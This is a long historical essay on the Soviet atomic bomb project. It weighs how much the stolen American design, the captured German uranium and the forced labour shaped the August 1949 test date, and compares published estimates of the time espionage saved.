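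The secrecy had the side effect of helping Kurchatov check the stolen information. A physicist who thought he was testing a colleague's hunch would do the calculation properly, and if his answer matched the American one, Kurchatov had evidence that the document was accurate. But the people who understood a problem best could not read the original report or send questions back to the agent who had supplied it.

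The Americans partly solved this difficulty for him by publishing the Smyth Report. Groves had authorised the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write the report, which also served as a guide to what the project's scientists could reveal. Reed and Kramish write that tens of thousands of Russian copies were in print by the end of 1945, although Military Review dates the Soviet edition to 1946.

The Smyth Report described in general terms how the Americans had separated uranium and made plutonium. Kurchatov's most secret papers went to only one or two people, but thousands of Soviet scientists and engineers could use the report as a textbook. Liya Sokhina, a chemist who extracted plutonium at the Mayak works in the Urals, recalled that both the American secrets and the Smyth Report had helped, but added that Soviet scientists still had to do the dangerous work of producing the metal.

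The Smyth Report left out implosion. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, objected strongly to Smyth's version of Chapter 12, which covered the bomb itself. The physicist Hans Bethe wrote another version, but Smyth's went to press. A Soviet engineer could legally learn from the book which industrial methods had worked, but Moscow depended on its agents for the design of the plutonium bomb.

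### The choice to copy the American bomb

Fuchs and Hall had described implosion separately, so their agreement was evidence that neither was lying. It did not prove that the bomb would work, because both men could have honestly repeated a mistake that everyone at Los Alamos shared. The laboratory did underestimate the bomb's power. Soviet agents reported an expected yield of 5 kilotons, equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT, which was about a quarter of what the bomb produced. The Trinity test and the bombing of Nagasaki then showed that the design Fuchs and Hall had described worked.

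Khariton became head of the new Soviet bomb laboratory, at Sarov, in spring 1946. He told Holloway that he and Kurchatov decided to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Holloway thinks RDS-1 was probably not an exact copy, because an exact copy would have cost more.

The designers had to do their own research to build from the description. At a 1996 reunion of Soviet bomb veterans in Dubna, which Reed and Kramish attended, several veterans recalled that early on they had to work out how an implosion unfolds, and measure how fast explosives detonate and what pressures they create. They also had to find the equation of state of the core material, which gives its density at each pressure, and its cross-sections, which give the chance that a neutron will be absorbed or cause a fission.

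Scientists at Los Alamos had already studied all of this, and some of the values may have been in Kurchatov's files. But a single wrong number, whether planted or miscopied, could have ruined the bomb. Soviet explosives also might not have behaved exactly like American ones.

The historian Michael Gordin has suggested that the checking may have used up the time that the theft gained, but the schedule of the last months suggests that it didn't delay the test. By the end of June 1949 the Soviet plants had made enough plutonium for one bomb, though deliveries continued until August. Assembly tests began on 18 August and the bomb exploded eleven days later. The designers could test explosives while the reactor was still running, because those experiments didn't need plutonium, and they seem to have been ready when it arrived. The schedule doesn't show how long they would have needed without the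 American design.

Fear of punishment made copying more attractive. Reed and Kramish write that the penalty for failure was execution. Holloway instead recounts a story the scientists told, in which Beria listed punishments in case the test failed, then replaced "execution" with "Hero of Socialist Labour" when it succeeded. Nobody has found such a list, and Holloway doubts that it existed, but he thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position.

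Beria distrusted the scientists, so the safest bomb to offer him was one that had already worked for the Americans. When the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov showed him plutonium metal, Beria asked how he could know that it was plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel how warm it was, and Beria replied that Alexandrov might just have heated it. Shortly after the Soviet test, Beria asked Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had watched the American tests of 1946, whether the explosion had looked the same.

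Soviet physicists resented using a stolen design when they could produce a better one themselves. Their own bomb, RDS-2, had half the diameter and two-thirds the weight of RDS-1. It gave twice the yield, about 40 kilotons, from less fissile material. But they did not test it until 24 September 1951. By Reed and Kramish's account, they began work on it only once they had RDS-1. The first three factory-built copies of RDS-1, which Khariton inspected that December, were already obsolete.

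An unaided Soviet bomb could have appeared before or after 1951, the year RDS-2 was tested. The designers of RDS-2 had already built and tested a working implosion bomb, which suggests that an unaided bomb would have taken longer. But they had also put off their own ideas to build that earlier bomb, so without it they might have finished their own design sooner.

### Skills that documents did not carry

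In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and that documents do not fully convey. They contrasted it with explicit knowledge, which is information "that can be formulated in words or symbols", according to a definition reprinted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, and which people can therefore store and copy. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would to some extent be uninvented, because anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the work even with the old documents.

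Los Alamos was one of their examples. They wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Teller not to go there because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

The Soviet project is a good test of the argument because its designers had American documents but no Los Alamos veteran to work with. They had serious trouble with plutonium. The Radium Institute devised a process for extracting it from used reactor fuel and predicted a purification factor of a million. In practice the factor was 860, and chemists had to redevelop the process from scratch. Plutonium dust caught fire and scattered through the building. Sokhina said that only 40 per cent of the metal made it through fabrication.

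Vladimir Barkovsky, who had handled technical intelligence for the KGB in London during the war, thought espionage could not have prevented this. He told the Dubna meeting that it was virtually impossible to steal the details of reprocessing, metallurgy and weapon fabrication.

The plutonium failures fit MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, but they may have another explanation. No confirmed Soviet source worked at Hanford, where the Americans extracted their plutonium, so the Soviet chemists may have lacked the Americans' manuals rather than their hands-on experience.

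Uranium metal is a clearer case of the Soviet Union obtaining a person who already knew how to do the work. Nikolaus Riehl had been the key figure in producing the metal for the German project, and after the war he went to the Soviet Union and helped set up production there. Holloway says he was the only German made a Hero of Socialist Labour when the bomb succeeded.

The success of RDS-1 is harder to reconcile with a strong version of the argument. The bomb worked at the first attempt, although none of its makers had built one before. Soviet physicists used the design despite their inexperience, and gained the experience they lacked by repeating the measurements. This is close to what MacKenzie and Spinardi mean by reinvention. But physicists will also repeat measurements when they distrust a document, not only when they cannot learn enough from it, and Khariton's staff had both reasons.

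### The dispute over credit

Soviet scientists received sole credit for the bomb while the Soviet Union lasted. Officials dismissed talk of Fuchs as imperialist propaganda. According to Military Review, Beria prepared a Soviet answer to the Smyth Report, with a chapter titled "The success of Soviet science is not accidental".

In 1992 the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service released a set of wartime documents to a Russian journal of the history of science, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998). Some former intelligence officers claimed that their information was behind the Soviet success. The scientists were furious and published records of their own work, the former British ambassador Rodric Braithwaite writes in History Today's *Catching Fuchs*. They freely admitted that intelligence had kept them off false trails, but it had also left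 many questions they had to answer themselves.

Khariton, by then in his late eighties, led the reply with Yuri Smirnov, a younger weapons designer. *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) rejected the claim that intelligence, rather than physicists, was responsible for the first Soviet bomb. *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993) covers a lecture at the Kurchatov Institute in which the two men pointed to Soviet nuclear physicists' work before 1941 and disputed Western accounts of the hydrogen bomb.

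Although RDS-1 was a copy, the hydrogen bomb is the best evidence of what Soviet physicists could do on their own by the late 1940s. In 1948 Fuchs passed on information about an American hydrogen bomb design, and the Soviet government set up two groups to study the problem. Zeldovich's group received the intelligence, but Igor Tamm's group, which included Andrei Sakharov, did not. The Soviet Union tested Sakharov's design first, in August 1953, and Holloway has found no evidence that intelligence played a part in it.

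Most of the physicists also could not reliably judge what espionage had contributed. At Dubna, speaker after speaker said he had worked without foreign intelligence, and Reed and Kramish asked how any of them could know. Some learned only around 1990 that Khariton had known about the stolen material and kept it from them. Khariton's testimony deserves more weight because he had seen some of the files and helped choose the American design, although his reputation was at stake too. The intelligence officers knew what they had delivered but saw little of how the laboratories used it.

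By 1996 Barkovsky had given up most of the officers' claim. He still thought intelligence had brought the first test forward, but he said the meeting had debunked the theory "that espionage had the most important role", because Soviet scientists had solved the scientific problems. Reed and Kramish were unsure how far to trust this modesty from a professional spy who told them nothing new.

Russian institutions now credit both the scientists and the intelligence services. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that intelligence helped to set the direction of research and prevented some mistakes, but would have been "useless" without Soviet calculations. In October 2025 Alexey Likhachev, the head of the state nuclear company Rosatom, called the work of the intelligence services crucial in launching uranium research, TASS reported. His description fits 1942, when reports from abroad helped to restart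 the research. The crash programme began in 1945, after Hiroshima, when Stalin had already been receiving intelligence on the bomb for three years.

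## Uranium, reactors and labour: what the Soviet Union had to build itself

Most of the people who worked on the Soviet bomb never saw the design that the physicists and intelligence officers argued about. They dug ore, refined uranium, put up buildings and dissolved reactor fuel in acid to obtain a few kilograms of plutonium.

Miners first had to find the ore. Chemists then turned it into uranium metal for the reactor, and later extracted the plutonium from the used metal. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) reports that each ton of uranium in the first Soviet production reactor yielded about 100 grams of plutonium. A bomb core took roughly six kilograms, so one bomb required at least 60 tons of uranium, before any losses. In May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide.

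### Soviet physics before the war

In 1939 and 1940 Zeldovich and Khariton worked out when a chain reaction in uranium would keep itself going. On average, each fission has to cause at least one more, a condition that physicists write with a number called k:

k = fissions in one generation ÷ fissions in the generation before

If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is exactly 1, the reactor runs at steady power. Reaching 1 with natural uranium is hard because uranium-238 absorbs many of the neutrons, impurities absorb some more, and others escape through the surface. A light material such as graphite or heavy water, called a moderator, slows the neutrons down, and slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. A larger reactor loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface. These losses are why a natural-uranium reactor needs tens of tons of uranium, and why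 both the uranium and the moderator have to be extremely pure.

Russian institutions rate this early work highly. Chernyshev (2025), who works at the weapons institute in Sarov, calls the 1939 calculations the first serious attempt anywhere to analyse moderators and reactor control. Kovalchuk and colleagues rank Soviet nuclear physics with that of the best laboratories in the world. They quote Konstantin Petrzhak, who discovered spontaneous fission with Georgy Flerov in 1940, as saying that without the war Soviet physicists might have achieved a chain reaction before 1942. Petrzhak and Flerov had repeated their experiment at night in a Moscow metro station to rule out cosmic rays as the cause of the fission.

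A review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books (1995) takes a less generous view of Soviet nuclear physics, describing it as not very strong and treating the discovery of spontaneous fission as an exception. Soviet physicists began building a cyclotron in the early 1930s but did not have it operating normally until the end of 1940.

Both judgements are fair, because the Soviet Union had excellent theorists but few people and little equipment. By Chernyshev's count, about 140 physicists and just over 100 specialists in radioactive materials were working on nuclear questions at the end of 1945. Petrzhak's claim about 1942 is hard to believe, if only because the country had hardly any uranium. In a 1940 survey, Kurchatov also saw only two ways to achieve a chain reaction: natural uranium with heavy water, or enriched uranium with ordinary water or possibly with carbon. The reactor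 he eventually built used natural uranium with graphite, and by then he knew that the Americans had made this work.

### The uranium shortage

Before the war, manufacturers used uranium mainly to make a yellow pigment, so few people had looked for it. Groves acquired ore through the Combined Development Trust, which, according to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Uranium later turned out to be fairly plentiful, but nobody in Moscow could count on that in 1945.

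Groves also tried to keep German uranium out of Soviet hands. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that American troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area about to become part of the Soviet occupation zone. Groves had American aircraft bomb the plant that made uranium metal for the German project.

The Soviet government passed a resolution on uranium mining in November 1942, but with little result. Early in 1943 it tried to buy uranium from the United States. American officials at first rejected the order, but Groves had them approve it because Moscow would have learned something about the American project from a refusal. He also hoped to follow the shipment to the Soviet laboratory. The Soviet Union bought 300 kilograms of uranium compounds and 10 kilograms of uranium metal, according to Oleynikov's *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*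 (2000).

Chernyshev argues that a crash programme before August 1945 would hardly have brought the bomb forward, because the Soviet Union had no uranium to work with. This is only partly convincing, because an earlier start would have meant earlier prospecting. Holloway says the Soviets had not prospected for uranium, and that they eventually found as much as they needed once they made it a priority. But the uranium in the first reactors came largely from Germany, and the Soviets could not get it before the spring of 1945.

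### The search in Germany

On 23 March 1945, at a meeting in Stalin's office, Beria proposed sending teams to look for German atomic technology and the people behind it. He put his deputy Avraami Zavenyagin in charge. Nearly 40 Soviet atomic scientists went, some dressed as secret police colonels. Kurchatov's laboratory had fewer than 100 staff at the time, and Oleynikov thinks the search must have stopped nearly all work there for about two months.

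A team at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, found almost 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide in the bombed plant. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, had already set off on a search of their own. At a factory in Berlin, a young bookkeeper directed them to a building where someone had experimented with uranium. The factory's records showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tons of uranium, but not where it had gone. The physicists had military counterintelligence arrest a Rohes manager. He refused to tell them where the uranium was, but by the next morning he had told his interrogators it was in Neustadt.

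Germany had about 20 towns called Neustadt, ten of them in the Soviet zone. Khariton and Kikoin visited nine and found no uranium. In the tenth, Neustadt am Glewe, they searched the warehouse of a leather works and saw only barrels of lead used for tanning. They were about to give up when the chief engineer mentioned that another firm had stored some barrels next to the lead. These held more than 100 tons of uranium oxide.

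In 1946 Kurchatov reported that the search had brought back 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds, and that this had "substantially changed the situation". The finds at Oranienburg and Neustadt made up at least two-thirds of that. Khariton later said Kurchatov thought the German uranium had saved a year. Holloway reports this as a year on the first reactor, and Oleynikov as a year on the whole project.

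The claim is second-hand, but the quantities support it. The experimental reactor took 46 tons of uranium. The first production reactor took about 150 tons according to Oleynikov, or 120 to 130 according to Diakov. Three hundred tons of oxide contain about 250 tons of uranium, enough for both reactors. Kurchatov's laboratory had only seven tons of oxide of its own, which was not enough for either.

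A continuing programme needed mines as well. The Soviets knew of undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and of the Jáchymov mine in Czechoslovakia, which could not supply much. According to Holloway, they found large deposits only in 1946, in the Erzgebirge, the mountains along the southern edge of the Soviet occupation zone in Germany. Eastern Europe supplied most of the uranium for the early project.

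### Riehl and the uranium metal

The reactors ran on uranium metal, and Soviet industry had made its first kilogram only in the autumn of 1944. The German company Auer, where Riehl was chief scientist, had been producing the metal for years. In mid-May 1945 Flerov and another physicist, Lev Artsimovich, both posing as colonels, found Riehl in a village west of Berlin and asked him to join them in the city for a few days. He later wrote that the few days lasted ten years. The Soviets kept him in a guarded house, away from his family, and took him to see crews stripping his company's plants. On 9 June they flew him to Moscow with his family and some of his staff. CIA's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, an account by an American intelligence officer who followed the case, describes him as having volunteered, which seems doubtful given that he was held under guard.

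Riehl set up production in a former munitions works at Elektrostal, near Moscow, with 14 German specialists and equipment from Auer. A large vacuum oven had gone to Siberia by mistake, and Zavenyagin sent a cargo plane for it. When he visited the laboratory, he asked the Russian workmen where each piece of equipment had come from, and they said Germany every time.

Riehl's group started with its German methods but soon replaced most of them. Riehl read in the Russian translation of the Smyth Report about a much faster way to purify uranium, and his staff had it ready by June 1946. A Soviet scientist suggested making the metal from a different uranium compound. Riehl assumed the idea came from spies, though other accounts trace it to experiments in a Soviet laboratory in 1944. Soviet engineers also supplied a better furnace than the German one.

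The process used calcium, which the Soviet Union did not produce at first, so planes carried it from a factory in Bitterfeld, Germany. American intelligence had already intercepted letters from Riehl's group, and a report that linked calcium with atomic explosives gave its officers the lead they had been waiting for. The Soviets made their first calcium in November 1946 but kept importing it until 1950.

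The CIA later judged that the Germans at Elektrostal had probably brought uranium metal production forward by six to twelve months in 1946. This saving cannot simply be added to Kurchatov's year, because if the Soviets had been short of uranium for another year, their own metallurgists could have used the time to work out how to make the metal.

Most of the other Germans worked on problems that had no bearing on the first bomb. Beria told the inventor Manfred von Ardenne to build a bomb, but von Ardenne feared that anyone who did so would never go home, so he offered to work on uranium enrichment instead. He and the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz ran institutes near Sukhumi on the Black Sea, where their groups studied isotope separation. RDS-1 did not need this work because it used plutonium. Another group designed a heavy-water plant that proved inefficient and came after the decision to use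 graphite. Oleynikov concludes that the Soviet Union could have built the bomb without the Germans but got it sooner with them. For the first bomb, the time saved was due mainly to Riehl's group and the captured uranium.

### Graphite and the F-1 reactor

The first reactor needed 25 to 50 tons of uranium metal and several hundred tons of graphite, according to an article that Vasily Emelyanov, who took part in the project, wrote for the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. Both materials had to be purer than anyone in industry had imagined. Even traces of boron, a common impurity in graphite, absorb enough neutrons to stop the reaction. A heavy-water reactor would have needed much less uranium, but the Soviet Union had no supply of heavy water.

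Kurchatov had been working on the design since 1943. His experimental reactor, F-1, started up at his Moscow laboratory on 25 December 1946, just over four years after the Americans achieved the first chain reaction in Chicago. Beria came to watch, but there was little to see, and he asked whether that was all and how he could be sure the reactor was running.

### The production reactor

F-1 was too small to make plutonium for a bomb, so the Soviets built a much larger reactor, known as A, at Chelyabinsk-40, a closed settlement in the southern Urals. It contained 1,050 tons of graphite, with 1,149 vertical channels for the fuel and control rods. The vertical channels made it visibly different from the American reactors at Hanford, where the channels ran horizontally. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes the first Soviet reactor as almost an exact copy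 of an American one, which may or may not be true of F-1.

Diakov dates the first chain reaction in reactor A to 10 June 1948 and says that twelve days later the reactor reached its full design power of 100 megawatts, at which it made about 100 grams of plutonium a day. The popular-science site Scientific Russia dates the first chain reaction to 8 June. The two dates may refer to different stages of the start-up.

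The reactor had problems almost at once. Its channels held short uranium cylinders in aluminium casings, and cooling water flowed between the casings and the aluminium lining of each channel. The aluminium corroded, the uranium swelled and cracked, and water leaked into the graphite. After each leak the operators had to shut the reactor down for up to ten hours and dry the graphite with air. By January 1949 the leaks were so frequent that they stopped the reactor altogether and replaced the lining of every channel. They restarted it on 26 March.

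Holloway remembered this shutdown as lasting a year. Diakov's figure of about three months is more reliable, because it comes with dates and draws on published documents and memoirs. It also fits his estimate that the reactor made 19 kilograms of plutonium in 1949, after 16.5 kilograms in 1948, which it could not have done if it had been idle for a year.

The plutonium was still inside the uranium fuel and had to be separated out. The operators removed the fuel after about 100 days, left it in a pool for another 30 to 40 days until the most intense radioactivity had decayed, and then sent it to the separation plant. In the interview *Yevgeny Ilyich Mikerin (born 1928)*, an engineer who worked at the plant says that it started in 1948 and produced its first plutonium in March 1949. The plant was so contaminated that there was talk of closing it. The first plutonium metal followed on 16 April,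 according to Diakov.

Even after the test, the Soviets had little plutonium. Chernyshev puts their stock at the end of 1949 at 19 kilograms, when the Americans had made about 950. Diakov estimates that reactor A had produced 35.5 kilograms by then. Part of the difference went into the first bomb, and part was presumably still in unprocessed fuel or in the plant's waste. Chernyshev's figure may actually be the output for 1949 alone, which was also 19 kilograms.

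### Who did the work

According to official figures that Holloway cites, over 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project in 1951.

| Work | People in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Uranium mining in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | about 200,000 |
| Prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union | over 100,000 |
| Construction | over 200,000 |
| Weapons laboratory, enrichment plants, plutonium works and similar sites | about 100,000 |

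About half of them were looking for uranium or mining it. The Manhattan Project had ore from the Congo and never needed a mining workforce on this scale. These figures overstate the effort behind the first bomb, because by 1951 the Soviets were also building more reactors and enrichment plants. In 1950 the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were involved, according to Carnegie Quarterly. That estimate is closer in time to the first test, but it was an outsider's guess. Either number is several times the Manhattan Project's peak of about 125,000.

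Many of these people were prisoners. The secret police department that handled uranium had grown out of the directorate that ran the mining and metallurgy camps. Viktor Shevchenko, the first director of its uranium research institute, had previously run the Norilsk nickel works, where many convicts died during construction. Prisoners mined uranium in Central Asia and put up the building for reactor A. Holloway writes that very few of the miners went free, even after serving their sentences. His breakdown for 1951 does not show how many of the 600,000 were prisoners.

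Some of the Germans were not much freer. In 1948 two scientists at a laboratory in Obninsk, Karl-Heinrich Riewe and a colleague named Renger, declared a strike, probably because their two-year contracts had run out and nobody would let them leave. The authorities accused them of sabotage, and Riewe was sentenced to 25 years in the camps. The state also offered Soviet scientists rewards. A decree Stalin signed in March 1946 promised a million roubles to whoever led the development of a working method for producing plutonium.

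Forced labour helps to explain why American forecasts were so inaccurate. In November 1945 Groves told the Senate that the Soviet Union, working in secret, would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb. He thought its ruined economy could not manage the job. Gordin points out that Groves had correctly identified the main obstacles as a shortage of uranium, run-down heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy. But he had not allowed for Stalin's ability to ignore civilian needs and take factories from Central and Eastern Europe.

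### What set the date of the test

The American project went through the same stages, so its dates show where the Soviet Union lost time.

| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chain reaction | 2 December 1942 | 25 December 1946 | 4 years and 3 weeks |
| First production reactor starts | Late 1944 | 10 June 1948 | About 3½ years |
| First test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 4 years and 6 weeks |

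Nearly all of the Soviet lag behind the United States already existed when the F-1 reactor started. Kurchatov could not have started it much earlier, because he did not have the 46 tons of pure uranium metal it needed. The Soviets then built their production reactor faster than the Americans had built theirs, but they lost that gain by taking more than 14 months from starting the reactor to testing a bomb, when the Americans had taken less than a year.

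The long shutdown caused by leaks in reactor A probably did not delay the first bomb or account for those extra months. Fresh uranium loaded after 26 March would have spent 100 days in the reactor and at least 30 in the pool, so it could not have reached the separation plant before August, but the Soviets had enough plutonium for a core by the end of June. Unless the operators shortened the cycle or put half-used fuel back in, the plutonium in RDS-1 came from uranium that had been in the reactor before the shutdown.

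The chemistry is a more likely cause. By the end of 1948 reactor A had made 16.5 kilograms of plutonium, more than twice what a core required, but there was no plutonium metal until April 1949. Extraction had gone badly, and Sokhina recalled a 40 per cent yield for fabrication. At that yield, 16.5 kilograms would have left 6.6, barely enough for one bomb. The calculation is crude because chemists could recover some of the scrap and had also lost plutonium before the metal stage. Still, it may explain why the reactor produced enough plutonium for two bombs in 1948 but supplied only one by the following summer.

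Plutonium production therefore set the date of the test. It was delayed first by a shortage of uranium and later by the difficulty of extracting and shaping the plutonium. Fuchs had delivered the American design in June 1945, but making the plutonium for it took four more years.

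## How many years espionage saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb as soon as it had the plutonium. The stolen American design could therefore have brought the test forward only if Soviet designers, working without it, would have finished after the plutonium was ready. Other stolen information could have saved time by speeding up plutonium production. Published estimates of the total time saved range from zero to more than three years, and most come with no statement of which effect they include.

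### The published estimates

In April 1951 the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Greenglass and Nunn May had together advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The staff had no Soviet documents. They counted Pontecorvo, who may have passed on nothing, and did not know about Hall. They were also judging the whole programme and the threat it posed in a future war, not just the date of the first test.

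Historians cite Holloway's estimate most often. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), he wrote that, on the best estimates, Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information. Other writers have reported this as a saving of one to two years or of two to three. The second range is closer to what he wrote. January 1951 to December 1952 is 16 to 40 months after the Soviet test of August 1949, so his dates imply a saving of about 1.3 to 3.3 years. A saving of one to two years would put the unaided bomb between August 1950 and August 1951, which excludes 1952.

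Holloway was more cautious than the people who quote him. He was reporting "best estimates" rather than his own calculation, and he described what the Soviet Union could have done, which is a weaker claim than saying what it would have done. Carnegie Quarterly, summarising the book, put the saving at "months or even years". In a 2018 interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he said only that the work would have gone more slowly.

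Richard Rhodes, in his 1995 history of the hydrogen bomb, estimated that espionage saved the Soviets two years. Ord explains that Rhodes based this mainly on when Soviet physicists learned that plutonium could fuel a bomb. They learned it from spies in March 1943 and would otherwise have found out in August 1945. Rhodes's two years therefore come from making the plutonium sooner and have little to do with the bomb's design. Ord himself repeats only the common figure of one to two years.

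Braithwaite, reviewing Frank Close's 2019 biography of Fuchs for History Today, cites a recent estimate that Fuchs's spying alone brought the Soviet bomb forward by six months to two years. This lower range is compatible with a higher figure for all the spies together, because without Fuchs, Moscow would still have had Hall and Greenglass, whose reports overlapped with his. Losing one spy would therefore have delayed the bomb less than losing all three.

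The Soviet participants left almost no estimates of how much time espionage saved. Barkovsky, the intelligence officer, thought it had brought the test forward but did not say by how much. Khariton relayed an estimate of one year, but for the time saved by captured German uranium. The nearest thing to an estimate from the designers is the 25-month gap between the test of the copied American bomb and the test of their own design, RDS-2.

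Gordin is the most sceptical. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), he called it an open question whether the spies' information saved any time, given how much work went into checking it.

| Estimate | Year | Time saved | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | 1951 | At least 18 months | Combined work of four suspected spies |
| Holloway | 1994 | 16 to 40 months | Soviet science could have produced a bomb by 1951 or 1952 |
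| Rhodes | 1995 | About 24 months | Early knowledge of plutonium |
| Gordin | 2009 | Possibly none | Checking took so much work |
| Figure quoted in History Today | About 2019 | 6 to 24 months | Fuchs alone |
| Ord | 2022 | 12 to 24 months | Common estimate |

### A critical-path calculation

A bomb needs both a design and a core, so the slower of the two sets the date:

test date = the later of (design ready, plutonium ready) + assembly time

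The calculation below assumes that the plutonium was ready on 18 August 1949, when assembly tests began, and that assembly took the eleven days from then until the explosion. The unaided dates are invented to show how the saving depends on them.

| Unaided design ready | Unaided plutonium ready | Unaided test | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August 1949 | 18 August 1949 | 29 August 1949 | None |
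| End of 1950 | 18 August 1949 | January 1951 | About 16 months |
| 18 August 1949 | August 1950 | August 1950 | 12 months |
| End of 1950 | August 1950 | January 1951 | About 16 months |
| End of 1950 | August 1951 | August 1951 | 24 months |

If Soviet designers could have finished their own bomb by 18 August 1949, the stolen design saved them a great deal of work but no time. If they would have needed until the end of 1950, the plutonium would have sat unused for 16 months. The last three cases assume that intelligence also sped up plutonium production. These savings overlap, so a theft that brings the design forward by 16 months and the plutonium by 12 saves 16 months, not 28.

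Intelligence did help with plutonium production. Before 1943 Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which the uranium and the moderator were evenly mixed, and they had calculated that such a reactor would need enriched uranium. According to Ord, they reconsidered after spies reported that the British and Americans were using natural uranium, and almost at once they found that the solution was to place lumps of uranium at regular intervals inside the moderator.

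It is harder to believe that this saved two years. Before the spring of 1945, Kurchatov had far too little uranium to build his reactor, whatever he knew. He would have learned from the Smyth Report in August 1945 that a reactor could run on natural uranium and make plutonium. The spies gave him a two-year start on the reactor's design. Without it, he would have had to fit that work into the 16 months before the F-1 reactor started in December 1946, which might have delayed him by some months.

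Soviet physicists might also have thought of plutonium independently. Ord dates the idea to May 1940 in the United States, July 1940 in Germany and early 1941 in Britain. Scientists in each country worked it out on paper before isolating any of the metal. The Smyth Report also revealed more than Groves intended. Its first edition contained a sentence about reactor poisoning that the second left out. Soviet readers compared the two line by line and realised that the subject was important.

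Espionage may have done more for the plutonium indirectly, by keeping a Soviet project alive during the war. Without a project, the Soviets might not have sent anyone to Germany in 1945 to look for the uranium that Kurchatov said saved a year. But Flerov may also have prompted the project. He noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet programme. A review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books expresses doubt that the letter would have been enough without the spies' reports.

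### How long an unaided design would have taken

The Americans took 957 days to get from the first chain reaction in Chicago to the Trinity test, and the Soviet Union took 978 days to get from the start of F-1 to its own test. Kurchatov's project was three weeks slower over this stretch, even though it had the American design and the Americans had to invent it. If Soviet designers could have worked as fast as Los Alamos without the stolen design, stealing it would have saved no time.

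Scientists at Los Alamos discovered in mid-1944, about 19 months after the first chain reaction, that plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb. They then took about a year to make implosion work. If Soviet physicists had taken the same time for each step, they would have discovered the problem in mid-1948 and had a bomb design in mid-1949, just in time for the plutonium. If implosion had taken them two and a half years instead of one, they would have finished at the end of 1950, as in the 16-month case above.

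The Soviet design effort would probably have been slower than the American one. The Americans had thought of implosion before they knew they would need it, which Ord considers lucky. They also had von Neumann, Teller and Kistiakowsky. F-1 was a small reactor, so the Soviet physicists might not have noticed the problem until plutonium came out of their production reactor in the spring of 1949. In that case, even a design effort as quick as the American one would have ended in the spring of 1950.

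Soviet designers did well when they had to invent something. The Americans tested their first large hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one based on a similar principle three years later. Fuchs had reported on an early Los Alamos meeting about the hydrogen bomb, but according to an account in The New York Review of Books, the ideas discussed there turned out to be misleading. The Soviet success is evidence of the designers' talent, but by 1955 they also had a well-equipped laboratory and experience from several atomic tests, which they lacked in 1946.

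Even if Soviet designers had failed completely at implosion, they could have built a gun-type bomb with the enriched uranium that Soviet plants began to produce in 1951. They would have needed a lot of it. Ord gives the Hiroshima bomb's load as 64 kilograms, about ten times the weight of a plutonium core. Still, this alternative makes it hard to argue that the stolen implosion design saved much more than three years, and it fits Holloway's estimate of 1951 or 1952. That date would have to be later if, without spies, the Soviets had been slower to choose gaseous diffusion for enriching their uranium.

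### Checking, inventing and luck

Gordin could be right that the theft saved no time, even if he is wrong that checking the stolen design used up the time it saved. Checking a design is easier than inventing one. A physicist who has the drawing of an explosive lens can make it, fire it and see whether the blast converges. Without the drawing he has to try many shapes, and he may spend years on an idea that cannot work, such as a plutonium gun. This is a convincing argument that the theft saved labour, but the saving did not bring the bomb forward if the plutonium was late.

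Gordin also conceded that the spies "surely saved much uncertainty". Reducing uncertainty about the design can save time, because uncertainty can delay a test even when the designers are on schedule on average. Suppose, again as an illustration, that unaided designers were equally likely to finish in August 1948, August 1949 or August 1950, while the plutonium was due in August 1949. Their average finishing date would match the plutonium's, but finishing a year early would not bring the test forward, while finishing a year late would delay it by twelve months. The average delay would therefore be four months, which a reliable stolen design would remove.

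Espionage also made the first test much less likely to fail, because it let Kurchatov copy a bomb that had already exploded twice. The Soviets had only enough plutonium for one bomb. At full power their reactor made about 100 grams a day, and if chemists turned 40 per cent of that into usable metal, as they did early on, a replacement core would have taken about five months. If an untried design had fizzled, it would have delayed the programme by at least that long, plus the time needed to find out what had gone wrong.

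### American forecasts of a Soviet bomb

Between 1945 and 1949, American officials and scientists made many forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Gordin notes that the forecasts he collected did not explicitly account for espionage, and that even Groves, who knew the most about it, seems not to have considered it. If the forecasts therefore describe a Soviet project without spies, they could serve as an independent check, because the gap between the forecast date and the first Soviet test in August 1949 would be the time saved.

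*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the official forecasts, which came from the agency's Office of Reports and Estimates. Those forecasts and Gordin's examples give a wide range of dates to choose from.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
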